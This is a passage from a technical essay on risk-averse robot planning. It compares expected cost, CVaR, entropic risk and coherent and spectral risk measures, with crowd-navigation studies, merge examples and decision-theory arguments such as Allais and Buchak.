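A chance constraint is another way to make a robot cautious. In *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) built a planner that caps the probability of hitting anyone at 5% for each time step. The cap applies to the crowd as a whole, which matters because small risks add up. If each of 12 people has an independent 1% chance of being in the way, the probability that at least one of them is in the way is 11.4%, which exceeds the cap even though each person's risk is well below it.

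Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples many action sequences and blends them into one plan, giving lower-cost sequences more weight. Here it samples 400 sequences of 20 steps, so it needs 8,000 joint probabilities in each planning cycle. The software saves time by scattering 20,000 random points over the area the robot might reach, calculating once how likely people are to be at each point, and reusing the results for every sequence. A sequence that breaks the cap gets such a high cost that it has almost no influence on the final plan. Below the cap, the cost still rises in proportion to the probability of a collision.

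Trevisan and colleagues sent a simulated robot down a 6-metre-wide corridor about 100 times in each condition. The pedestrians steered around one another and the robot, but all the planners used forecasts in which pedestrians kept a constant velocity. In another test, pedestrians could suddenly turn diagonally, and the forecasts included that possibility. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached the end without a collision, and the average time.

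| Pedestrians | Ordinary MPPI, using only the average predicted path | Scenario-based planner with a cap | Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86%, 18.8 s | 99%, 19.6 s | 100%, 19.1 s |
| 8 | 61%, 18.8 s | 96%, 20.3 s | 98%, 19.7 s |
| 12 | 43%, 19.0 s | 96%, 21.3 s | 98%, 19.9 s |
| 8, with sudden turns | 78%, 19.7 s | 95%, 20.9 s | 99%, 19.7 s |

With 12 pedestrians, the risk-aware version of MPPI more than doubled the success rate of ordinary MPPI and took less than a second longer. The risk-aware version and the scenario-based planner both had a 5% limit on collision probability. The highest collision probability in a run averaged 2.0% for the risk-aware version with four pedestrians, 3.4% with eight and 4.0% with twelve. For the scenario-based planner, it was about 5% in all three cases.

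Not all of the gain can be credited to risk aversion. Ordinary MPPI ignored uncertainty and planned around each person's average path, so it computed the cost of the average response. A risk-neutral planner that averaged costs over possible paths would also have kept its distance, but Trevisan and colleagues did not test one. Their own planner in effect includes such an average, because a penalty proportional to the probability of a collision is an expected cost. It is still unclear how much the cap adds to that penalty.

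The comparison of the two capped planners also helps explain freezing. Their success rates are too close to separate, but the scenario-based planner was slower and its times varied far more. It followed the centre of the corridor closely, which often took it into risky positions. If it could find no plan within the cap there, it relaxed the cap or braked. Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI avoids risk even below the cap, and in a bad position it can still choose the plan that gets it out soonest. However, the cap isn't guaranteed to hold, because the blended plan may break it even if none of the heavily weighted sequences does, and people may not move as predicted. In a 65-second test with a real robot and five pedestrians, the collision probability averaged 2.3% and peaked at 5.4%, with no collisions.

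The robot kept moving even though the forecasts ignored its plan, but this does not contradict Trautman's argument, because the cafeteria was more crowded. The average speeds and times imply a route of about 35 metres, so 12 pedestrians spread along it would amount to roughly 0.06 per square metre. The density in the cafeteria was up to 17 times as high.

### Training a robot to be risk-averse

In some robots, a neural network chooses each movement directly instead of comparing candidate plans. Reinforcement learning trains the network in simulation to earn a high reward. Designers can still choose between an expected value and a risk measure, but they apply it to the rewards of whole training episodes.

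Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, trained such a network in a crowd simulator called CrowdSim and then retrained its last layer for three objectives. The first was average reward, and the second was CVaR, here the average reward over the worst 25% of episodes. The third was a value from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give rare extremes extra weight. In 5,000 test episodes with 10 pedestrians who could not see the robot, the average-reward version reached its goal without a collision 29.4% of the time. The prospect-theory version did so 34.3% of the time by moving a little more slowly, and the CVaR version did so 2.8% of the time.

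The reward function explains much of that last figure, which seems to count heavily against CVaR. The robot earned reward for progress towards the goal and lost some for every step it took. A collision had no penalty of its own but ended the episode, so the robot could earn no more reward for progress and lost no more for taking steps. The CVaR version did raise the lowest rewards, as it was trained to do: its reward at the 1st percentile was −0.029, compared with −0.172 for the version trained on the average. But a low reward need not mean a crash, and a risk measure can protect people only from harms included in the cost function.

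*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) applies CVaR to a safety cost that is highest for collisions and near-collisions. During training, the software tracked this cost over recent episodes and gave safety more weight in the robot's objective when the average of the worst 5% exceeded a set budget. Compared with an earlier method that described prediction errors in the same way, this training raised success rates by 1.68, 3.28 and 4.72 percentage points in three kinds of crowd that moved differently from those in training. Li and colleagues credit the whole training procedure, of which CVaR is one part. In familiar crowds, the earlier method already succeeded 97.3% of the time, and even their full system, which also used better-shaped error regions, was not clearly safer.

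In all three unfamiliar crowds, the robot trained with CVaR collided less often than one using the earlier method, but scored slightly worse on social distance, a measure of how much room a robot leaves people. Its successes therefore did not come from staying further away. Its training penalised collisions and very close passes, but gave it little incentive to leave people more room than it needed to avoid them.

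## Would a larger collision penalty do the same job?

Nishimura and colleagues found that a larger collision penalty kept the robot further from the person but, unlike a larger θ, did not consistently make it yield more often. An engineer might still suspect that the penalty had the wrong size or shape. In the merge example, a risk-neutral car goes first despite a 3% chance of a collision because the collision costs only 100. At a cost of 200, the expected cost of going would be 7.94, and the car would wait. On this view, using the average was fine, and the engineer had set the cost of a crash too low.

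### Caution as a matter of cost

The view has strong backing in expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty. Its best-known argument is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. A candidate plan is a lottery over human responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms:

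- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with the same third lottery does not change which of them is better.

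If someone's preferences satisfy all four, we can attach a number to each outcome so that they always prefer the lottery with the better average. For a robot, that number is a cost. It need not equal a repair bill or the seconds lost, and a strong aversion to crashes simply appears as a very high cost for a crash. (Someone who would accept no chance of a crash, however small, violates continuity, and is back with the car that never leaves the garage.)

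Preferences between lotteries also determine how far apart the options are on a numerical scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller considers a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

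We can do the same with the merge. We keep the cost of a smooth merge at 2 and of waiting at 6, and ask what chance of a collision, p, would make going first exactly as good as waiting. The collision must then cost 2 + 4/p. If we answer one in a thousand, that cost is 4,002. If we instead set the cost at 100, going first is as good as waiting when the chance of a crash is 4.1%, a risk hardly anyone would accept to avoid a short wait.

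Published cost functions often fail this kind of test. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined reward functions that researchers had used to train simulated cars, and reported the implied preferences for the nine where they could be worked out, one of which came from a racing video game. Seven of the nine scored a trip that ends in a crash halfway through higher than leaving the car parked. The other two scored parking higher than a certain crash, but even the stricter one would score driving higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. A risk measure could not have fixed the seven, because the crash is certain and there is no spread of costs for the measure to act on.

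### Entropic risk is an expected cost

Entropic risk fits within expected utility theory. The logarithm and the division by θ in its formula never change the order of two plans, so ranking plans by entropic risk is the same as ranking them by E[exp(θ × C)], the expected cost after each cost C is replaced by exp(θ × C). Multiplying these new costs by a positive number or adding a constant to them also leaves the ranking unchanged, so we can rescale them until a smooth merge again costs 2 and waiting costs 6. The collision then costs 127 when θ is 0.005 and 165 when θ is 0.01. When θ is 1, the value in Nishimura's risk-averse runs, the collision cost has 42 digits.

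For a single decision with one kind of accident, then, raising θ has the same effect as raising the collision penalty. The two differ when a planner adds up costs over many time steps, because entropic risk applies the exponential to the total, whereas a penalty changes the cost of each step.

Suppose a near miss costs 50 and can happen at either of two time steps. Under plan A, half of the possible futures contain a near miss at both steps, and the other half contain none. Under plan B, every future contains exactly one, equally likely to come at either step. Both plans have a 50% chance of a near miss at each step, so their expected costs are equal however large we make the penalty. But with θ at 0.01, plan A has an entropic risk of 62 and plan B has an entropic risk of 50.

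Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning. The result covers rewards that depend only on the current state and action, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If two such reward functions rank every possible course of events in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. So no per-step reward can have a total equal to the exponential of another reward's total.

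The theorem doesn't rule out a penalty that would have made Nishimura's robot yield. Skalse and Abate note that a per-step reward can make any one fixed behaviour optimal, provided the behaviour involves no randomness and depends only on the current state. They also allow that, in environments where the state reveals everything that came before, the step costs can be adjusted to match. But that takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the adjusted costs would produce different behaviour in other environments.

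A planner that samples whole futures can avoid the difficulty by adding up each future's cost before applying the exponential, though this makes computation harder in longer problems. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* (2026) explains that efficient step-by-step methods remain available when a utility function is applied to each step, but this changes what the objective means. Applying the function to the total avoids that change but usually rules those methods out.

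### CVaR and a collision cost of 982

CVaR comes surprisingly close to a larger penalty too. If the chance of a collision is p, and p is at most 10%, then the CVaR of going first at 10% is

(100p + 2 × (0.10 − p)) / 0.10 = 2 + 980p

The expected cost of going, with the collision cost raised from 100 to 982, is

982p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 980p

When the chance of a collision is at most 10%, a car that minimises CVaR makes the same choice between going and waiting as a risk-neutral car with a crash penalty nearly ten times as high. Both go only if that chance is below 0.41%.

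The two scores start to differ above 10%. The last column of this table is the average of ordinary expected cost and CVaR. Waiting scores 6 in every column.

| Chance of a collision | Expected cost, collision at 100 | CVaR, α = 10% | Expected cost, collision at 982 | Half expected cost, half CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 7.39 |
| 3% | 4.94 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| 10% | 11.8 | 100 | 100 | 55.9 |
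| 15% | 16.7 | 100 | 149 | 58.4 |
| 60% | 60.8 | 100 | 590 | 80.4 |

Once collisions fill the worst 10% of outcomes, a higher chance of collision no longer raises CVaR. This makes no difference while the car can wait at a cost of 6. But suppose a lorry has stopped across the lane, and the car can only swerve, with a 15% chance of a collision, or brake, with a 60% chance. CVaR at 10% is the same for both. If the collision after swerving cost 101 instead of 100, the car would brake. With 16 sampled responses per plan, two collisions are enough to fill the worst 10%, so a plan that crashes in two samples has the same CVaR as one that crashes in all 16.

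The minimisation form of CVaR from Rockafellar and Uryasev explains why a collision cost of 982 works only while p is below 10%. In that form, every unit of cost above a threshold s counts ten times, and s is chosen to minimise the total. While p is below 10%, the best threshold for going first is 2, so a collision counts as 2 + 10 × 98 = 982. Above 10%, the best threshold is 100, and no cost exceeds it. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) describes this as an expected utility with a kink whose position must also be optimised. Because that position is optimised separately for each plan, each plan gets its own cost scale, whereas expected utility theory requires one scale for all plans. Even below 10%, a merge that cost 4 when it went smoothly would need a collision cost of 964 instead of 982.

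CVaR also ignores improvements outside the tail. A plan that costs 50 in one future out of ten and nothing in the others has the same CVaR at 10% as a plan that always costs 50. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) uses this property in a method that first finds the lowest possible CVaR, then looks for the lowest expected cost that preserves it. Partway through a plan with the lowest CVaR, the robot can switch to any behaviour that is guaranteed to keep the total cost at or below the value at risk, and the CVaR stays the same. This would settle the exact tie between swerving and braking, but if the collision costs were 101 and 100, the car would still brake.

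A weighted sum, such as CVaR plus λ times the expected cost, doesn't depend on exact ties. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends its method to this objective. In the table's last column, swerving scores 58.4 and braking 80.4, and raising the cost of the first collision to 101 barely changes the comparison. The car still waits when the chance of a collision is 3%.

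### The independence axiom

CVaR falls outside expected utility theory because it violates independence. For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero, the axiom requires that

A is at least as good as B exactly when (A with probability p, otherwise C) is at least as good as (B with probability p, otherwise C)

The usual defence is that C either happens or doesn't. If C happens, the choice between A and B made no difference, so C should not influence that choice.

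CVaR breaks the axiom when both merge plans are mixed half-and-half with a certain cost of 100, as if there were a 50% chance that a vehicle behind hits the car whatever it does. Before the mixing, at an α of 10%, waiting has a CVaR of 6 and going has a CVaR of 31.4, so waiting is strictly better. In the mixture, waiting leads to a cost of 100 half of the time and going does so 51.5% of the time. The worst 10% of outcomes are now all collisions under both plans, so both have a CVaR of 100 and CVaR ranks them equally. Expected cost keeps its original ranking in the mixture, whether the collision costs 100 or 982, and so does entropic risk.

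A different mixture of futures reverses the car's choice. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the other driver will leave at an exit before the merge, in which case both plans have zero cost. The worst 10% of futures are then those in which the driver stays, so each plan's CVaR is its expected cost in those futures. Going scores 4.94 and waiting scores 6, so the car now chooses to go instead of waiting.

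### The case for breaking it

Many people violate independence and don't regard it as a mistake. The economist Maurice Allais gave the classic example in 1953. In the first choice, one option is $1 million for certain, and the other is an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. In the second choice, the options are an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people take the chance at $5 million.

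No set of utilities fits both answers. Someone who takes the certain million must prefer an 11% chance of $1 million to a 10% chance of $5 million plus a 1% chance of nothing, since the other 89% is the same either way, but the second answer implies the opposite preference. A planner that scored each option as 0.9 times its CVaR at 10% plus 0.1 times its average, with winnings in place of costs, would make the popular choice both times.

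Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends such preferences with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. Expected utility theory explains a choice by two attitudes: how good each outcome is and how probable it is. Buchak adds a third, which is how much weight a person gives to what happens in the worse cases. For the merge, her formula amounts to

score = 100 − r(chance of no collision) × 98

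The score is the worst cost minus r(p) times the saving from a smooth merge, where p is the chance of no collision and r is a risk function that runs from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the score is the expected cost of 4.94. Buchak's standard example of a cautious person has r(p) = p², which gives 7.8, so that person would wait. CVaR at 10% is the case where r stays at 0 until p reaches 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Here p is 0.97, so r(p) is 0.7 and the score is 31.4, as before.

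Because of that flat stretch of r, CVaR gives the same score to a 15% and a 60% chance of a collision. With r(p) = p², the scores are 29.2 and 84.3. Buchak's arguments for giving worse outcomes extra weight therefore support using some risk measure, but they give no particular reason to ignore everything outside the tail.

One of those arguments is that expected utility theory merges two different reasons for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who would both choose one cup of coffee over a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of having one. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give a similar example and recommend keeping values and risk attitudes separate in a model, so that we can track what each contributes.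 In a planner, a collision cost of 982 combines an estimate of the damage with a degree of caution, so if a softer bumper halved the damage, the engineer would have to separate the two to work out the new cost.

The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that mild caution about small gambles can force an expected utility maximiser into absurd caution about large ones. For example, a planner using entropic risk with θ at 0.1 only just refuses a coin flip between losing 1 and saving 1.1, but it must also refuse a coin flip between losing 10 and saving any amount at all. CVaR with a tail fraction of 95% refuses the small gamble too, but accepts the larger one once the saving exceeds about 11.1. With a low tail fraction, such as 10%, CVaR loses this advantage and rejects any coin flip that could lose anything.

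### What defenders of expected utility reply

One reply is that the Allais lotteries leave out regret. Regret makes getting nothing after turning down a certain million worse than getting nothing when there was never much hope. Once we count it, the popular choices no longer conflict with the theory. A robot doesn't feel regret, but its designers might reasonably treat a crash it could have avoided by waiting as worse than an unavoidable one.

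Taken far enough, this strategy can turn any preference into an expected cost. For CVaR at 10%, the same collision would need a penalty of 982 in a plan with a 3% chance of it, 655 in one with a 15% chance, and 165 in one with a 60% chance. Buchak concedes that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has found a consistent way to redescribe her theory like this, but she objects that the resulting numbers don't correspond to anything recognisable in a person's preferences. Adding the same constant to every original utility ought to change nothing, but it can change the ranking of the redescribed outcomes.

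Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, question the evidence for Buchak's theory. If an outcome is a person's whole life, including the prize, rather than the prize alone, her model is risk-seeking on one natural formulation of the Allais choices.

The most damaging objection to violating independence is that it can lead people to make a sequence of choices that is worse, whatever happens, than another sequence available to them. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, raises this objection against Buchak. (The sure-thing principle is a close relative of independence.) The driver who will probably leave at the exit is an example. Before the exit, the best plan under CVaR at 10% is to go first if the driver stays. Once the driver has stayed, the best choice is to wait. A car that foresees this change will accept an added cost of, say, 0.5 to commit itself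 to going first, because that plan scores 5.44 and waiting scores 6. Yet it could have gone first without the commitment, which would cost 0.5 less in every possible future.

Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a dominated sequence when a better one is available. But she argues that the better sequence isn't available to someone who foresees changing her mind, because she can never choose all of it at once. Buchak compares the person's earlier and later selves to two players in a game who reach one result when both would prefer another. That is unfortunate, but neither player has been irrational. A person can also avoid the problem by settling on a plan and sticking to it.

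The first defence is harder to make for a robot, because its engineers write the rule for every moment in advance and can therefore choose the whole sequence together. They could build a robot that keeps to its plan, although one that replans several times a second is designed not to.

### Tuning the penalty or tuning the risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone raise a more practical objection. They accept that a designer can make a robot more cautious by reshaping its costs, but warn that this quickly becomes "cost function hacking" and can make the robot behave irrationally unless the designer is careful. Such tinkering seems to be common. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that designers of automated driving systems set collision penalties by hand, and that no safety standard defines safety in a form they could use to set them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous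 Driving* concluded that most of the reward functions it reviewed came from trial and error.

But someone also has to choose α or θ. Majumdar and Pavone leave open which measure suits a given application, and suggest learning it from how people assess risk. That may not give a stable answer because, according to Clatterbuck and colleagues, different methods of measuring people's attitudes to risk give different results even about which people are more cautious.

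An engineer can calibrate any of these settings by asking what chance of collision is acceptable. A car that goes first only if the chance of a collision is below 0.41% could use a collision cost of 982, CVaR with α at 10%, or entropic risk with θ at about 0.038. These three cars behave identically in that merge but differ when the possible outcome is milder than a collision. Suppose the car only has to brake hard, at a cost of 20, if the other driver doesn't yield. The car with the larger collision penalty goes first unless the chance of hard braking is above 22%. The limit is about 17% for the car that uses entropic risk and 2.2% for the one that uses CVaR. An engineer who only wants fewer crashes would probably find the CVaR car far too hesitant, and could raise the collision penalty instead.

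## What properties should a robot's risk measure have?

An engineer can tune a collision penalty, CVaR and entropic risk so that all three lead to the same decision in one merge, but their decisions will still differ in another. Researchers can write down general requirements, called axioms, and reject any measure that breaks one, instead of comparing measures case by case. Financial mathematicians did this in the 1990s, and Majumdar and Pavone brought the method to robotics in 2017.

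### The certification agency

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it had all four. CVaR is coherent, but value at risk is not. Majumdar and Pavone pointed out that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk. They hoped roboticists would agree on a standard in the same way.

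To explain what the axioms mean for a robot, they imagine a Robot Certification Agency. Before deploying a robot, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can pay for whatever happens, including fuel, wear and repairs after a crash. The robot's risk is the size of that deposit. If the costs in the merge example were in thousands of dollars, a risk-neutral agency would require $4,940 before letting the car go first. An agency using CVaR at 10% would require $31,400, and one preparing for the worst case, $100,000.

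The agency is only a teaching device, since in practice the robot's own software calculates the score and uses it to rank plans. But the argument depends on all costs being in money, which Majumdar and Pavone list as a separate axiom. They took this axiom from finance, where a risk measure applies to gains and losses in units of some reference instrument, such as a currency (Hamel, 2018, *Monetary Measures of Risk*).

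### The six axioms

In the list below, C and C′ are uncertain costs and ρ(C) is the deposit for C.

- Monotonicity: if C is no higher than C′ in every possible future, ρ(C) is no higher than ρ(C′). A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain does not need a larger deposit.
- Translation invariance: ρ(C + c) = ρ(C) + c for any fixed amount c. A $5 toll on every trip adds $5 to the deposit.
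- Positive homogeneity: ρ(b × C) = b × ρ(C) for any b of at least zero. Stating a robot's repair bills in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by 100.
- Subadditivity: ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′). Two delivery robots need no more money together than they do separately, because one may do well when the other fails.
- Comonotone additivity: ρ(C + C′) = ρ(C) + ρ(C′) if C and C′ always rise and fall together. Two robots that slip on the same icy mornings get no discount.
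- Law invariance: if C and C′ have the same probability distribution, ρ(C) = ρ(C′). A car that is equally likely to cost 1 or 10 needs the same deposit whether the expensive trips happen in sun or in rain.

The first four are the coherence axioms. Control engineers still use them as a starting definition, as in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025). Majumdar and Pavone took the other two from later work in finance.

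### How mean-variance and value at risk fail

Majumdar and Pavone test mean-variance on two controllers that face the same four equally likely disturbances. With λ at 1, the scores are:

| | Costs in the four futures | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Controller B | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 |

A robot that minimises mean-variance chooses B whenever λ is above about 0.44, even though B's cost is never lower than A's and is higher in one future. This violates monotonicity. A's lower cost in that future reduces its average by 0.25 but raises its variance by 0.5625, which mean-variance penalises. A smaller λ does not prevent the mistake if the costs are larger, because multiplying them all by ten lowers the threshold to about 0.044.

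They test value at risk with the earlier example of a plan that could cost ten billion. Three futures have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. One plan costs 1, 2 and 3 in these futures, and the other costs 1, 1.99 and ten billion. Value at risk at 30% is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so the robot chooses the second. CVaR at 30% is 2.67 for the first and about 6.7 billion for the second.

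The second plan has a slightly lower cost in one future, so this choice does not violate monotonicity. Of the six axioms, value at risk breaks only subadditivity. Suppose a robot has to pass two people, each of whom has an independent 6% chance of stepping into its path, and each collision has a cost of 100. At an α of 10%, the value at risk is zero for passing either person alone but 100 for passing both, because the chance of at least one collision is 11.6%. Akella and colleagues consider this a limitation for robots, which often have to assess several risks together, though they add that every measure is useful for some task.

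### Mixtures of CVaRs

The table compares seven aggregates. Upper semideviation is the root-mean-square amount by which the cost exceeds its average, with below-average costs counted as zero. Its weight here is at most 1.

| Aggregate | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity | Comonotone additivity | Law invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
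| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average plus upper semideviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Value at risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mean-variance | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The table follows Majumdar and Pavone's except in one cell. They list mean-variance as satisfying only law invariance, but it is also translation invariant, because adding a fixed amount to every cost raises the average by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) proves translation invariance for a family of measures that includes mean-variance.

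A theorem from mathematical finance describes every measure that meets all six axioms. Each one is a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail fractions:

ρ(C) = w₁ × (CVaR at α₁) + w₂ × (CVaR at α₂) + …

where the weights are not negative and sum to 1. (There may be infinitely many terms.) Such measures are called distortion risk measures or spectral risk measures. Expected cost and the worst case belong to the family as the two extremes of CVaR.

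A planner that works from samples can apply the theorem by sorting a plan's sampled costs from lowest to highest, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. The weights must sum to 1 and never decrease as the costs rise. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, controller A scores 3.0 and controller B scores 3.1, so the robot sensibly chooses A. Those weights are equivalent to a mixture of 40% expected cost, 30% CVaR at 75%, 20% CVaR at 50% and 10% worst case.

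Value at risk is also a weighted sum of sorted costs, but it puts all of its weight on one sample and none on the worse ones. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that a measure of this form is coherent exactly when its distortion function is concave, which means that worse outcomes never get less weight. The subadditivity axiom therefore excludes value at risk, which ignored a cost of ten billion. Under any measure that meets all six axioms, the plan with that cost scores at least its expected cost of two billion, and the other plan scores at most 3.

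The family also includes measures that reflect differences within the tail that CVaR misses. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) presents an obstacle-avoidance method for vehicles that works with any spectral measure. One of its examples is the Wang measure, whose weights rise smoothly from the best outcome to the worst. With its parameter at 1, the measure treats a 3% chance of a collision as if it were 19%, a 15% chance as 49% and a 60% chance as 89%. The car facing a stopped lorry would therefore swerve. The preferences of Buchak's cautious person, whose risk function is p², also fit into the family.

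Majumdar and Pavone state the theorem for any finite set of outcomes, which is a little too general. The merge example has only two outcomes, with probabilities of 97% and 3%, so two costs can have the same distribution only if they are identical, and law invariance therefore excludes no measures. A measure that treated the 3% chance as 1% would meet all six axioms but score going first at 2.98, which is below the expected cost of going first and so below every mixture of CVaRs. The theorem does hold when all outcomes are equally likely, as a planner's samples usually are.

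### What the axioms leave open

Expected cost and worst-case cost both satisfy the axioms, but the car goes if it minimizes expected cost and waits if it minimizes worst-case cost. The axioms rule out some ways of being cautious but don't determine how cautious the robot should be.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a driving example in which this matters. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and a group of pedestrians is on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that someone steps in front of it. If it slows gently, some pedestrians think it is giving way, and the chance rises to 1%, but any collision would be at a lower speed. The cost of a collision is the square of the impact speed, so it is 225 if the car keeps its speed and 175 if it slows.

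The expected cost is 0.225 for keeping speed and 1.75 for slowing, so a risk-neutral car keeps its speed. A worst-case planner slows. A planner using CVaR slows only if its tail fraction is below about 0.13%. All three risk measures satisfy the six axioms. The car could also avoid any collision by braking hard or moving a metre sideways, but this would worsen comfort, traffic flow or lane-keeping. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best under every risk measure and every tolerance.

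Other researchers have looked for axioms that do pick out a single kind of measure. Blier-Wong and colleagues start from a family that generalises Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR:

ρ(C) = the minimum over m of { m + E[ℓ(C − m)] }

Here m is money paid in advance and ℓ(x) is the penalty on the amount x that the payment doesn't cover. The penalty max(x, 0)/α gives CVaR, (exp(θx) − 1)/θ gives entropic risk, and x + λx² gives mean-variance.

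CVaR is the only monotone risk measure in this family that satisfies both positive homogeneity and a technical axiom called prudence. Entropic risk is the only one that satisfies a version of the independence axiom limited to mixtures made by tossing a fair coin. Blier-Wong and colleagues note that only expected cost satisfies both positive homogeneity and independence. An engineer who wants a risk-averse measure from this family therefore has to give up one of these two properties.

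That result depends on accepting the family. Its defining axiom concerns two institutions that toss a coin to decide which bears which of two losses. The axiom requires that a side payment agreed beforehand can cancel the extra risk the toss creates. This makes sense for banks, but a robot choosing a plan has nobody to trade with. The axiom is also restrictive, because an average of two CVaRs with different tail fractions below 100% violates it but satisfies all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms. The only measures that satisfy both sets of axioms are mixtures of expected cost and a single CVaR.

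Another derivation of CVaR uses an axiom called no reward for concentration, which requires the risk of certain combined positions to equal the sum of their separate risks. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, call this axiom "arguably quite strong". They replace it with a weaker axiom, aversion to concentrated risks, and show that the measure must then be a function of CVaR and the expected cost. With three more standard axioms, the measure must be CVaR. But neither their result nor Blier-Wong and colleagues' determines the tail fraction.

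### When costs are not money

Few of the planners described so far measure costs in money. The traffic-weaving planner, for example, adds squared accelerations to penalties for closeness, so the total isn't an amount that could be deposited. Converting every cost to dollars would make it possible to interpret the risk as a deposit again, but engineers would then have to put a price on injuries.

The premise matters most for positive homogeneity, which entropic risk does not satisfy. Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom on the grounds that multiplying every cost by the same number only changes the units. But entropic risk stays consistent under a change of units if the engineer converts θ as well as the costs, because θ is an amount of caution per unit of cost. A θ of 0.01 for each dollar is 0.0001 for each cent. A collision that costs $100, or 10,000 cents, has the same exponential term in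 both units, and a score of $6.87 becomes 687 cents.

An owner who could pay a $1,000 repair bill but would be bankrupted by a $1 million bill has good reason to become more cautious as the amounts grow, even though all the costs are in money. Positive homogeneity rules this out. So does comonotone additivity, because a cost always rises and falls with itself, so the deposit for C + C must be twice the deposit for C. Entropic risk, however, can increase caution too quickly, as in the earlier example, where it ruled out every coin flip that might lose 10.

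*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) defines a convex risk measure, a term from finance, as one that satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity. Convexity means that a blend of two costs scores no higher than the same blend of their scores. A convex measure that is also positively homogeneous is coherent. Entropic risk is convex but not positively homogeneous, so its caution depends on the scale of the costs. Control engineers began using it in 1972, according to Akella and colleagues, long before anyone proposed the coherence axioms.

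The dependence on scale is still a practical nuisance for engineers who tune a cost function by hand, because they have to adjust θ whenever they rescale the costs. Entropic value at risk, which Akella and colleagues recommend alongside CVaR, avoids this by choosing θ automatically:

entropic value at risk = the minimum over θ of { entropic risk at θ + (1/θ) × log(1/α) }

With α at 10%, going first has a best θ of about 0.05 and a score of 80.2, so this measure is much more cautious than CVaR at the same tail fraction. The measure is also coherent. If every cost doubles, the best θ halves and the score doubles.

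Some of the axioms have uses that do not involve money. Monotonicity and translation invariance, for example, together prevent errors in a robot's cost estimates from growing as they pass through the risk measure. Suppose the robot's estimate of a plan's cost is wrong by at most 1 in every future. The true cost is then never more than the estimate plus 1, so by these two axioms the true score is at most 1 higher than the estimated score. By the same argument in reverse, it is at most 1 lower. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a study of robot navigation, relies on this property because the robot learns by repeatedly updating its cost estimates from earlier ones.

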